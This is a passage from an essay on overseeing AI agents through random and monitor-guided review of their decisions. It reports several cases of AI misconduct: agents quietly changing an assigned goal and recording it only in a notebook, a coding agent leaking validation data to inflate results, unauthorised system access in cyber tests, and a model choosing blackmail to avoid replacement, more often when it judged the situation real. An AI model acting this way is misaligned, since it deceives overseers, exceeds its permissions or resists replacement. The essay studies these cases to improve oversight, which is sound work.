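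Even knowing which agent was responsible would help a supervisor somewhat. Suppose four agents had each made 500 of the hospital's 2,000 decisions, and a model had a 53% chance of naming the one that made the decisive error. If the supervisor took all 100 checks from the named agent's work, her chance of drawing the error would be about 11%, compared with 5% if she spread them across all 2,000 decisions. But the models in these studies already knew that the run had failed. A hospital with a plausible forecast doesn't know whether its run failed, and *The Horizon Gap*, a survey by Chen and colleagues, finds that a single pass-or-fail result becomes less informative as tasks get longer.

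### Planted changes that pass every test

AgentMonBench, a benchmark by Sun and colleagues, tests whether an AI monitor can pick out decisions that a user would want to verify and point to the evidence for them. No one has to know beforehand that something has gone wrong. The benchmark has three parts, each with 100 cases from software engineering.

SpecGAP tests whether a monitor notices choices that the instructions leave open. Sun and colleagues deleted 484 requirements from detailed task documents that came with finished programs. The monitor sees the shortened document and the original program, and must identify the important behaviours the document no longer specifies. For example, a missing rule about how to score unanswered questions could reverse a ranking of AI models.

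In SilentSwap, Sun and colleagues leave the document unchanged and make five alterations to each program. These alterations contradict the document but pass all the program's existing tests. For example, one might replace a requirement for an exact match with a looser test for similar meaning, so that the program still produces a score but the score measures something else.

1. An AI model chose a behaviour that the document described and that had a clear place in the code.
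2. A model changed that behaviour with as small an edit as possible. It also wrote a new test that the original program would pass and the altered one would fail.
3. A separate reviewing model rejected changes that affected several behaviours or depended on artificial exceptions.
4. The researchers ran the existing tests before and after each alteration, and accepted it only if the program passed both times and the new test detected the difference.
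5. They then combined all five alterations and ran the existing tests again. They also confirmed that each new test failed only when its own alteration was present, whether or not the other four were.

The third part is FeedbackTrace, the test on real coding sessions mentioned earlier. It gives the monitor the record up to a user's objection.

SilentSwap shows that a program can pass all its tests and still break its specification. It doesn't show how often this happens by accident, because the researchers kept only changes that passed the tests. The Bun port relied on an exceptionally large test suite, and most programs have far fewer tests.

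A 5% random sample probably wouldn't find these changes either. If five of the hospital agent's 2,000 decisions were of this kind, the sample would have a 23% chance of including at least one. The reviewer would at least be likely to recognise a change in the sample, because she could compare the code with a written requirement.

### How well current models pick out decisions

Sun and colleagues scored the monitors with several measures, all running from 0 to 1. The table uses four of them:

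- Semantic F1, for SpecGAP, measures how well the monitor identifies the missing requirements. An F1 score falls if it misses real ones or reports false ones.
- Localization correctness, for SilentSwap, measures whether it finds the code responsible for each change.
- Change correctness, also for SilentSwap, measures whether it understands how the behaviour changed.
- Evidence hit rate, for FeedbackTrace, is the share of sessions in which the monitor cites at least one of the log entries that annotators had selected as evidence.

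Two other AI models judged the first three, and Sun and colleagues averaged their scores. A program calculates the hit rate.

They also tested organising the material into what they call an evidence-grounded behaviour graph. Software that doesn't use a language model collects pieces of evidence and their locations. In a log, it groups the user's request with the agent's actions and reply, then links related groups so that the monitor can follow one activity through the record. The table gives the score with the original material first, then the score with the graph.

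| Monitor | Semantic F1 | Localization correctness | Change correctness | Evidence hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.46 → 0.51 | 0.43 → 0.57 | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.55 → 0.61 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.49 → 0.56 | 0.51 → 0.56 | 0.69 → 0.73 | 0.55 → 0.61 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.48 → 0.53 | 0.51 → 0.61 | 0.68 → 0.71 | 0.51 → 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.19 → 0.26 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
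| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.12 → 0.22 | 0.19 → 0.23 | 0.14 → 0.16 | 0.34 → 0.37 |

The graph usually helped monitors, but more with finding things than with understanding what they found. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, was much better at locating changes with the graph but no better at explaining them.

The scores may understate what these models can do, because Sun and colleagues ran all eight monitors with extended reasoning off or set to low, presumably to limit cost. The two on the low setting, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, were the best at understanding the planted changes.

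Long inputs lowered the evidence hit rate. Without the graph, the average over three of the models fell from 0.67 in the shortest third of sessions to 0.42 in the longest third. The graph raised it by about 0.11 in the longest third. But the median session in that third had only about 86,000 tokens, and the record of a project lasting months could be many times longer.

### What a monitor adds to a sample

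With the graph, seven of the eight monitors had an evidence hit rate between 0.57 and 0.61. This gives some support to the earlier calculation for importance-weighted sampling, which assumed the monitor had a 50% chance of marking the decisive error as important. If the hospital's monitor had a 60% chance, the supervisor's chance of reviewing the error would rise from 21% to about 24%. Her time is the main limit, since she can review only 80 of the 200 decisions on the monitor's list. If she read the whole list, her chance of seeing the error would be about 60%.

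These estimates assume that the results carry over to a much longer project and that the list is that short. The hit rate alone doesn't penalise false alarms, so a monitor could raise it by citing more of the log. The benchmark also favours errors that people notice, because it only includes sessions in which a user objected. If nobody at the hospital ever realised that dropping the records was a mistake, a benchmark built this way would leave it out.

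Sun and colleagues also tried their method with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on five research tasks. The monitor checked the plan for ambiguities, reviewed changes to it, and checked whether the evidence supported the conclusions. In one task, the agent had added examples derived from the validation data (data set aside to measure performance) to the training data, which made its method look better. The agent told the user about the key problem in all five tasks with the monitor and in none without it. These cases illustrate how a monitor could work, but five selected examples aren't enough to estimate how often it would succeed.

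In the validation-data case, if the agent added the examples in a single step, a 5% random sample would probably have missed it. A reviewer could find the problem more easily by starting from the surprising improvement and asking where the new training examples came from.

### Healthy scores and an unread notebook

A recent case at Anthropic is more favourable to random sampling. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company published a Risk Report on 14 August 2026 covering events up to 15 July. One chapter of the report describes failures in Anthropic's own safety work. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*, an essay on the lessons for people who use agents, retells several of them.

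Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to find training data that would make a model misbehave, so that it could study the problem. The agents shared a notebook, and a program scored the data they produced. The researchers mainly followed the scores, the data and the agents' summaries. One agent became uncomfortable with the task. It decided to stop looking for new techniques and refine existing ones, and recorded the decision in the notebook. Other agents read the entry and made the same choice.

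The scores still looked normal because the agents kept producing and improving data. After three days, someone noticed that progress was slower than expected, opened the notebook and found the explanation.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the document, regards this as a failure of process, perhaps combined with a lack of trust, and not as a sign that Claude was misaligned. The commentary questions whether Anthropic should want Claude to go along with such a request, and argues that if Claude is going to refuse, it needs to be free to say so. Either way, the people in charge didn't know for three days that their agents had changed the goal.

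Reviewing a daily 5% sample of the agents' decisions would probably have caught this on the first or second day, though that is an inference from the published accounts. Several agents had adopted the new policy, so it would have affected many of their decisions. Even if it had affected only a tenth of a day's decisions, 20 random checks would have had an 88% chance of including at least one of them. The reviewer would have needed little background, because the reason was in the notebook in plain language. Checking a sample of the scores or the finished data would have been much less useful.

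Random checks work best on a change that affects a lot of the work and leaves a readable explanation. The case differs from the hospital's in both respects. The decision to drop incomplete records is a single entry, and the agent has no reason to explain it.

### When a check stops running

Two other cases in *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* involve faults in the safety checks themselves. In one, a program that should have detected dangerous biological requests didn't run on conversations with contractors who were giving feedback on Claude. The fault lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and affected about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal testing had switched off both the program's ability to block such requests and the labels that would have sent them to a reviewer.

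Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the stored conversations. People then examined 62 that it had marked as high-risk and that weren't deliberate tests. They found no misuse that would have given an attacker practical help.

A random sample would have exposed the missing check if the reviewer had looked for the detection program's label. If she had only read the conversations, she would almost certainly have found them harmless. This is again an inference, but the fault affected every conversation, so a sample of one would have been enough to show that the label was missing.

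In the other case, Anthropic had misconfigured a filter that should have kept certain published transcripts out of its training data. The mistake lasted for several generations of models, until the company found it while investigating strange behaviour in a new one. Reading random samples would have been a slow way to find a few tens of thousands of transcripts in a very large training collection. The essay recommends regularly feeding such filters an example they should catch, which would have tested this one directly.

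Serious incidents can also be too rare for random sampling to find reliably. In an assessment of its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic describes an AI-assisted search of roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search found three incidents. A 5% random sample would have required reading about 7,000 transcripts and would have had a 14% chance of including at least one of the three.

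The search left out a set of transcripts in which Claude had also had internet access, and this set contained a fourth incident. The company noticed the omission only in August, while preparing material for METR. Random checks might have revealed it sooner. If the missing set made up 1% of all transcripts from such tests, checking 300 random transcripts for internet access would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one from that set.

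### Reviewing code when AI writes most of it

Most organisations don't publish cases like these, so there is little evidence about how people review agents' work in practice. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides detailed figures for one software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to double their output with AI within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before accepting them.

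By April 2026 the developers had roughly reached the target, and the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The total number was 3.1 times what it had been in early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times. Review changed in several ways:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
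| A review by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of pull requests approved without a written comment stayed at about half. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many without comment. Reviewers may read a change carefully and approve it without comment, so these figures don't measure how many changes people examined.

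The share of changes with a written comment nearly halved, but there were so many more changes that the number with comments rose by roughly half to two-thirds. People don't usually choose what to comment on at random, so the comments can't give a reliable estimate of the company's overall error rate. If the commented changes had been a random sample, the company would have had more information about that rate than before, but its chance of catching any particular bad change would still have fallen by almost half.

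Quality didn't suffer by the coarse measures available. The company accepted AI-authored changes as often as others of similar size, and the share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly. Developers weren't especially likely to open a bug fix soon after an AI-authored change. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss outages, undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain.

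So the company may have moved much of its review to AI without losing anything important, or it may have accumulated problems that hadn't surfaced by April 2026. A random sample could help distinguish these possibilities. If engineers drew 300 accepted changes and spent an hour or two on each, they could directly estimate how often serious defects got through, though they would miss any they couldn't recognise. They could also record which of those defects the AI reviewer had missed.

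## Whether audits change behaviour and whether reviewers stay alert

The calculations so far mostly assume that the hospital's agent works the same way whether or not anyone will check it, and that the supervisor is as alert on her hundredth decision as on her first. But the prospect of a review might make the agent more careful, either everywhere or only where reviewers look, and a supervisor who rarely sees a mistake may stop noticing them. Most of the evidence on both points is about people, and only some of it applies to AI agents.

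### Audits of village roads

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) tested whether audits reduce theft from road projects in 608 villages in Java. In 2003, the villages were about to surface dirt roads with sand, rocks and gravel. The projects were funded by grants from a national programme and cost about $8,900 on average. The government's audit agency normally inspected about 4% of them. Olken picked areas at random and told the 283 study villages there, before construction began, that auditors would certainly come. The other 325 villages kept the usual chance of an audit.

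Olken needed a measure of theft that didn't come from the officials. Once the roads were finished, engineers dug ten holes at random places in each one and measured the layers of material. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken used this information to estimate what each road cost, and compared the estimate with what the village claimed to have spent. Some sand always blows away or sinks, so he also built four short test roads to see how much material normally disappears. The engineers worked separately from the government auditors, who went through the accounts and inspected the sites. Villagers didn't hear about the engineers' survey until it began.

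About 28% of reported road spending was missing in villages with the usual chance of an audit, compared with 19% in villages that expected one. Olken puts the reduction at about eight percentage points across his analyses, although one of them found a drop of less than five points, which could have been chance. Villages that auditors had already visited during construction did about as well as those still waiting for a visit. This suggests that the threat of an audit, rather than the auditors' corrections, reduced the missing spending.

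Relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road in audited villages than in the others, and relatives of village officials were eight points more likely. On average, 30% of the surveyed households had such work. The auditors didn't examine who got the jobs, so officials may have replaced one kind of corruption with another. Or they may have hired relatives because they trusted them to build a good road. Olken finds the first explanation somewhat more likely but doesn't consider it proven.

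Even where an audit was certain to happen, almost a fifth of the money was missing. The auditors found at least one problem in 90% of villages, but most of the problems were procedural, like a missing receipt, and didn't prove theft. Prosecutions were rare, and officials had more to fear from the public meeting where auditors read out their findings, or from the next election. Olken estimates that an audit reduced missing spending to about 6% where the village head faced an election within two years.

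### What this means for an agent

These results also give reason for caution about spot checks. The comparison villages already had a 4% chance of an audit, close to the hospital supervisor's 5% coverage, and more than a quarter of their spending was missing. Olken had no group with zero chance of an audit, so he can't say how much theft the 4% chance prevented, but a lot clearly remained.

A village would probably never see an auditor, but someone will certainly review 100 of the hospital agent's decisions. A sample of that size would probably expose a habit of cutting corners but miss a single lapse, so the prospect of review should discourage the habit much more than the lapse.

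Being caught also has to matter to the agent. Someone who weighs the risks will break a rule if the gain is larger than the expected penalty. With a 5% chance of review and a 50% chance that the reviewer recognises the fault, the penalty has to be more than 40 times the gain to deter them. A village head could lose an election, but it isn't clear what an agent could lose. Its developer might retrain or replace it, but whether the agent considers that while it works may depend on how the developer trained it. Christiano's counterfactual oversight avoids this question, because training on the reviewers' verdicts can improve an agent even if it doesn't care about being caught.

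A developer could repeat Olken's experiment fairly cheaply by starting many copies of an agent from the same saved state, telling half of them that someone may review any of their decisions, and comparing the two groups' error rates. The developer should also check parts of the work that reviewers normally ignore, as Olken did when he looked at who got jobs on the projects.

The experiment depended on measuring the depth of the gravel, which officials couldn't change by altering their accounts. Officials reported prices accurately, probably because anyone could look them up, but overstated quantities, which are harder to verify. Olken's estimates suggest that the audits led villages to spend more on their roads rather than change their reports, though this result was not statistically significant.

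For the bed forecast, the ward staff's nightly counts could serve the same purpose as the holes in the road. But if a reviewer can check the agent's work only against the agent's own account of it, the prospect of an audit may lead the agent to improve its account without improving its work.

### Checking fewer patients in clinical trials

Clinical trials resemble long AI projects in some ways. They can last for years, and an early mistake, such as enrolling a patient who doesn't qualify, can undermine what follows. Sponsors send monitors to the participating hospitals to compare the trial's data with the original medical records. In a doctoral thesis, Klatte cites an estimate that these comparisons take up to 25% of a trial's budget. Researchers have therefore tested whether monitors can check much less.

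The largest of these tests to compare full with reduced checking, called ADAMON, covered 213 sites in 11 trials. Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring*, assigned each site at random to one of two approaches:

- Under full checking, monitors compared all the data for every patient with the medical records.
- Under reduced checking, they confirmed that every patient existed and had consented, but checked the other key data for as few as 20% of patients, or at least 50% at sites with noticeable problems. In the riskier of the trials included, they also checked everything for one patient per site, to catch systematic errors.

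Auditors who didn't know which approach a site had received later examined the files of 1,618 patients. They found at least one uncorrected major violation for 64% of patients at the fully checked sites and 59% at the others. After adjustment for differences between trials and sites, the approaches did almost equally well. Full checking could have lowered the share of patients with a violation by at most 8.2 percentage points, and it took monitors 2.7 times as long on site.

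The sample was also representative. Monitors found problems for 64% of the patients they examined under reduced checking and 62% under full checking. This supports using a sample to estimate an error rate and find systematic problems.

The study is weaker evidence that checking a sample prevents errors. Most patients had a major violation under either approach, and sites did no better with later patients than with earlier ones, so neither approach seems to have prevented many mistakes. If full checking prevented few mistakes, reducing it would let few more through. Brosteanu and colleagues attribute many of the violations to complicated and ambiguous trial rules, and note that some sponsors responded weakly to what monitors found. Full checking did seem better at getting serious adverse events reported. Of those that sites had reported late or not at all, 18% were still unreported under full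 checking and 31% under reduced checking. The study also excluded the riskiest trials.

A similar French experiment, OPTIMON, produced less favourable results for reduced checking. According to Klatte, 40% of patients at sites with reduced checking had a major problem in their records, against 34% at fully checked sites. The researchers had decided beforehand to tolerate a difference of up to 11% in their main measure. They estimated 8%, but couldn't rule out a difference as large as 22%. Breaches of the rules on who could join a study affected 12% of patients under reduced checking and 6% under full checking.

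Cochrane's *New monitoring strategies for clinical trials* combines the two experiments. It estimates that a patient's risk of having a major problem left uncorrected was 3% higher under reduced checking, with a 95% confidence interval from 19% lower to 33% higher. Cochrane is moderately certain that reduced checking is no worse, but a 33% increase would matter to most sponsors.

The same review describes a large HIV trial in which every site received central checks of its data and also checked its own records. Some sites, chosen at random, also received annual visits. Monitors recorded major problems for 6.4% of participants at the visited sites and 3.8% at the others. The visits may not have been worth their estimated extra cost of $2 million, since none of the problems missed without them would have seriously affected patients' safety or the trial's results.

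### What made the trial records checkable

The auditors in ADAMON averaged only 2.6 hours per patient, because much of the context already existed in writing. Hospitals had their own medical records, and each trial's protocol specified in advance who could join, what treatment they should receive and what staff had to measure. Brosteanu and colleagues turned each protocol into a manual that listed what counted as a major violation, so an auditor could judge one patient's file without learning the history of the whole trial.

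Patients' records also depend on each other less than an agent's decisions do. A missing signature on one patient's consent form doesn't make the next patient's blood test wrong. If one decision early in the hospital's project spoils the data for everything after it, we can't infer much from the success of sampling in ADAMON about the chance of finding that decision.

At the hospital, written agreements about each stage of the work could take the place of a protocol. They would have to be clear and simple, because the ADAMON trials suggest that bad rules can cause many violations.

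### Sites with warning signs

Many trial managers use central data to decide which sites to visit. In TEMPER, a study of three cancer trials, Stenning, Cragg and colleagues tested whether this works (*Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials*, 2018). Their warning signs included late forms, unusual rates of side effects and departures from the protocol. They paired 42 sites that had set off such warnings with similar sites that had set off few or none, and sent monitors to both. Unlike ADAMON and OPTIMON, TEMPER was not randomised.

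Monitors found new major or critical problems at 88% of the sites with warnings and 81% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many of the problems involved asking patients to renew their consent after minor changes to the information about side effects. Without those problems, the figures were 86% and 60%, so the warnings were of some use. A smaller study that Klatte describes found a much clearer difference, with serious problems at 11 of the 12 sites that statistical checks had picked out and two of the nine others.

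Stenning and colleagues learned how little the warnings added because they also visited sites without them. If they had visited only the sites with warnings, a success rate of 88% would have looked excellent. A supervisor who relies on an AI monitor to choose decisions for review has the same reason to include some random ones. If she finds errors nearly as often in the random decisions as in those the monitor picked, the monitor isn't helping much.

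### Reviewers who rarely see an error

People searching for a target in a series of images miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues, searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later experiments found the effect in searches for letters, road hazards, weapons in luggage and signs of cancer.

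Training doesn't remove the problem. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites studies in which untrained people missed 40% or more of rare targets and radiologists missed up to 30%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* says airport screeners are susceptible too and describes the effect as particularly stubborn.

People may miss rare targets for at least two reasons. In an experiment with 60 people, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attributed most of the misses to drifting attention. People may also demand stronger evidence before they report something they seldom see. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combine earlier experiments to study this kind of shift. Shorter sessions might help reviewers stay attentive,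 but a fully attentive reviewer could still demand stronger evidence before reporting a rare error.

The hospital supervisor has minutes or hours for each decision and can reread the log, so a 30% miss rate from searching pictures for a few seconds at a time can't be applied to her directly. She should still worry that as agents improve and errors become rarer, she may get worse at recognising the ones that remain. If her recognition rate fell from 93% to 70%, 100 clean checks would put an upper limit of about 4.3% on the error rate, instead of 3.2%.

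Evidence about people who supervise agents is consistent with this but includes few measured miss rates. Mitchell and colleagues connect it to an old observation that as systems do more by themselves, their operators get less practice and are less prepared to step in. They cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* refers to flight-simulator studies in which pilots made errors about 55% of the time, even though the information they needed to catch the automation's mistake was available. Unlike a reviewer working from a log, however, pilots have to act quickly.

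Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers and teaching them to recognise fatigue. Rotation would take a lot of time at the hospital, where each new reviewer might need 300 hours to learn the project. Limiting the supervisor to five decisions a day would take less staff time, and she would finish 100 in 20 working days. Inattentive reviews can also harm later work if developers train the agent on the verdicts, because it then learns from approvals that nobody thought about.

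### Planting errors to measure the miss rate

The supervisor can't tell from her own verdicts how many errors she missed, but a colleague can measure this by planting some:

1. The colleague copies 20 decisions that he has good reason to think are sound, and puts one error into each copy.
2. He mixes the copies with the 100 decisions from the random draw. The supervisor reviews all 120 without knowing which ones he altered.
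3. When she has finished, he counts how many planted errors she found and removes the copies from the results.

Suppose she finds 12 of the 20 planted errors. Her estimated recognition rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 36% to 81%. If she also found three real errors among the 100 sampled decisions, the best estimate of the true number is 3 ÷ 0.6, or five. Without the planted errors, she would have reported an error rate of 3% instead of 5%. Given only the uncertainty in her recognition rate, the sample could contain from about four to eight real errors. If she had found no real errors, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 5% for the project's error rate at a 60% recognition rate, or about 8% at a 36% recognition rate.

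Once she knows the project, the test takes only two hours, for 20 more decisions at six minutes each. A more precise answer requires many more planted errors. Even if she found 48 out of 80, the interval would run from about 48% to 71%.

An average can also hide a low recognition rate for subtle errors. The reviewer's 12 out of 20 might consist of nine of ten obvious errors and three of ten subtle ones. Her estimated recognition rate for subtle errors would then be 30%, with an interval from 7% to 65%. The colleague should therefore record the kind of error he plants each time and make some hard to find. The changes that Sun and colleagues made in SilentSwap would be a good model, because they contradicted a program's specification but passed all its tests.

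He can plant only the kinds of error he can think of. If nobody at the hospital has realised that incomplete records come mostly from night admissions, nobody will plant an error that depends on that fact, and the supervisor's score won't show whether she would recognise one.

Two reviewers can estimate how many errors they missed without using planted errors. Suppose they independently review the same 100 decisions. One finds six real errors, the other finds five, and three of these are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first one's errors, so she probably found about half of all the errors, which puts the total at about ten. Together they found eight, so about two remain. This assumes that the errors one reviewer finds are no more likely than the rest to be found by the other. If both overlook the same subtle errors, the estimate will be too low.

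Planted errors might also help keep the supervisor alert. With five real errors and 20 planted ones among 120 decisions, she would see an error about once in every five decisions instead of once in 20. The evidence that this helps is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven methods that Wolfe and colleagues tried for improving detection of rare targets. The only one that worked was to insert short bursts in which targets were common and searchers learned whether they had been right. Adding common targets of another kind did not help. The bursts also produced more false alarms, so the colleague should also count how many sound decisions the supervisor wrongly rejects.

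A short practice session with feedback before each day's reviews would be closer to the method that worked than scattering errors through the sample. But the scattered errors are still needed to measure the reviewer's miss rate, because she may be unusually attentive during practice.

### Agents that recognise a test

Developers usually test a model in artificial situations before releasing it. If the model recognises a test, it may behave differently than it would in real use, making the results misleading. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) placed AI models in an invented company, where they could blackmail an executive to try to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 55% of the runs in which its output described the situation as real, but in only 6.5% of those in which its output described it as a test. The experiment didn't assign these beliefs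 at random, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap. The model is also old by now, but a gap this large makes it risky to assume that good behaviour in a test will continue in real work.

Drawing decisions from finished work avoids much of this problem. The hospital's agent is doing a real project with real records, so it has no artificial situation to recognise. As in Christiano's scheme, it also can't tell which decisions someone will review. The engineers who measured the Indonesian roads had a similar advantage, because the officials had built the roads without knowing about the survey.

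The planted errors don't undermine this, because the agent never encounters them. The colleague tests the supervisor by adding them to copies of the log after the agent has finished.

A developer can also use the sample to check its earlier tests. Suppose reviewers find errors in three of 300 decisions from tests and in 12 of 300 from real projects. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large. The agent may be more careful in tests, or the real projects may be harder. Reviewers could check the second explanation by comparing tasks of similar difficulty.

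Sampling real work can't fully replace tests, because it shows only how the agent has behaved in situations that have already occurred. The hospital needs to know what its agent would do with live patient data before it grants access. An artificial test is then one of the few sources of evidence, even though the agent may recognise that it is being tested.
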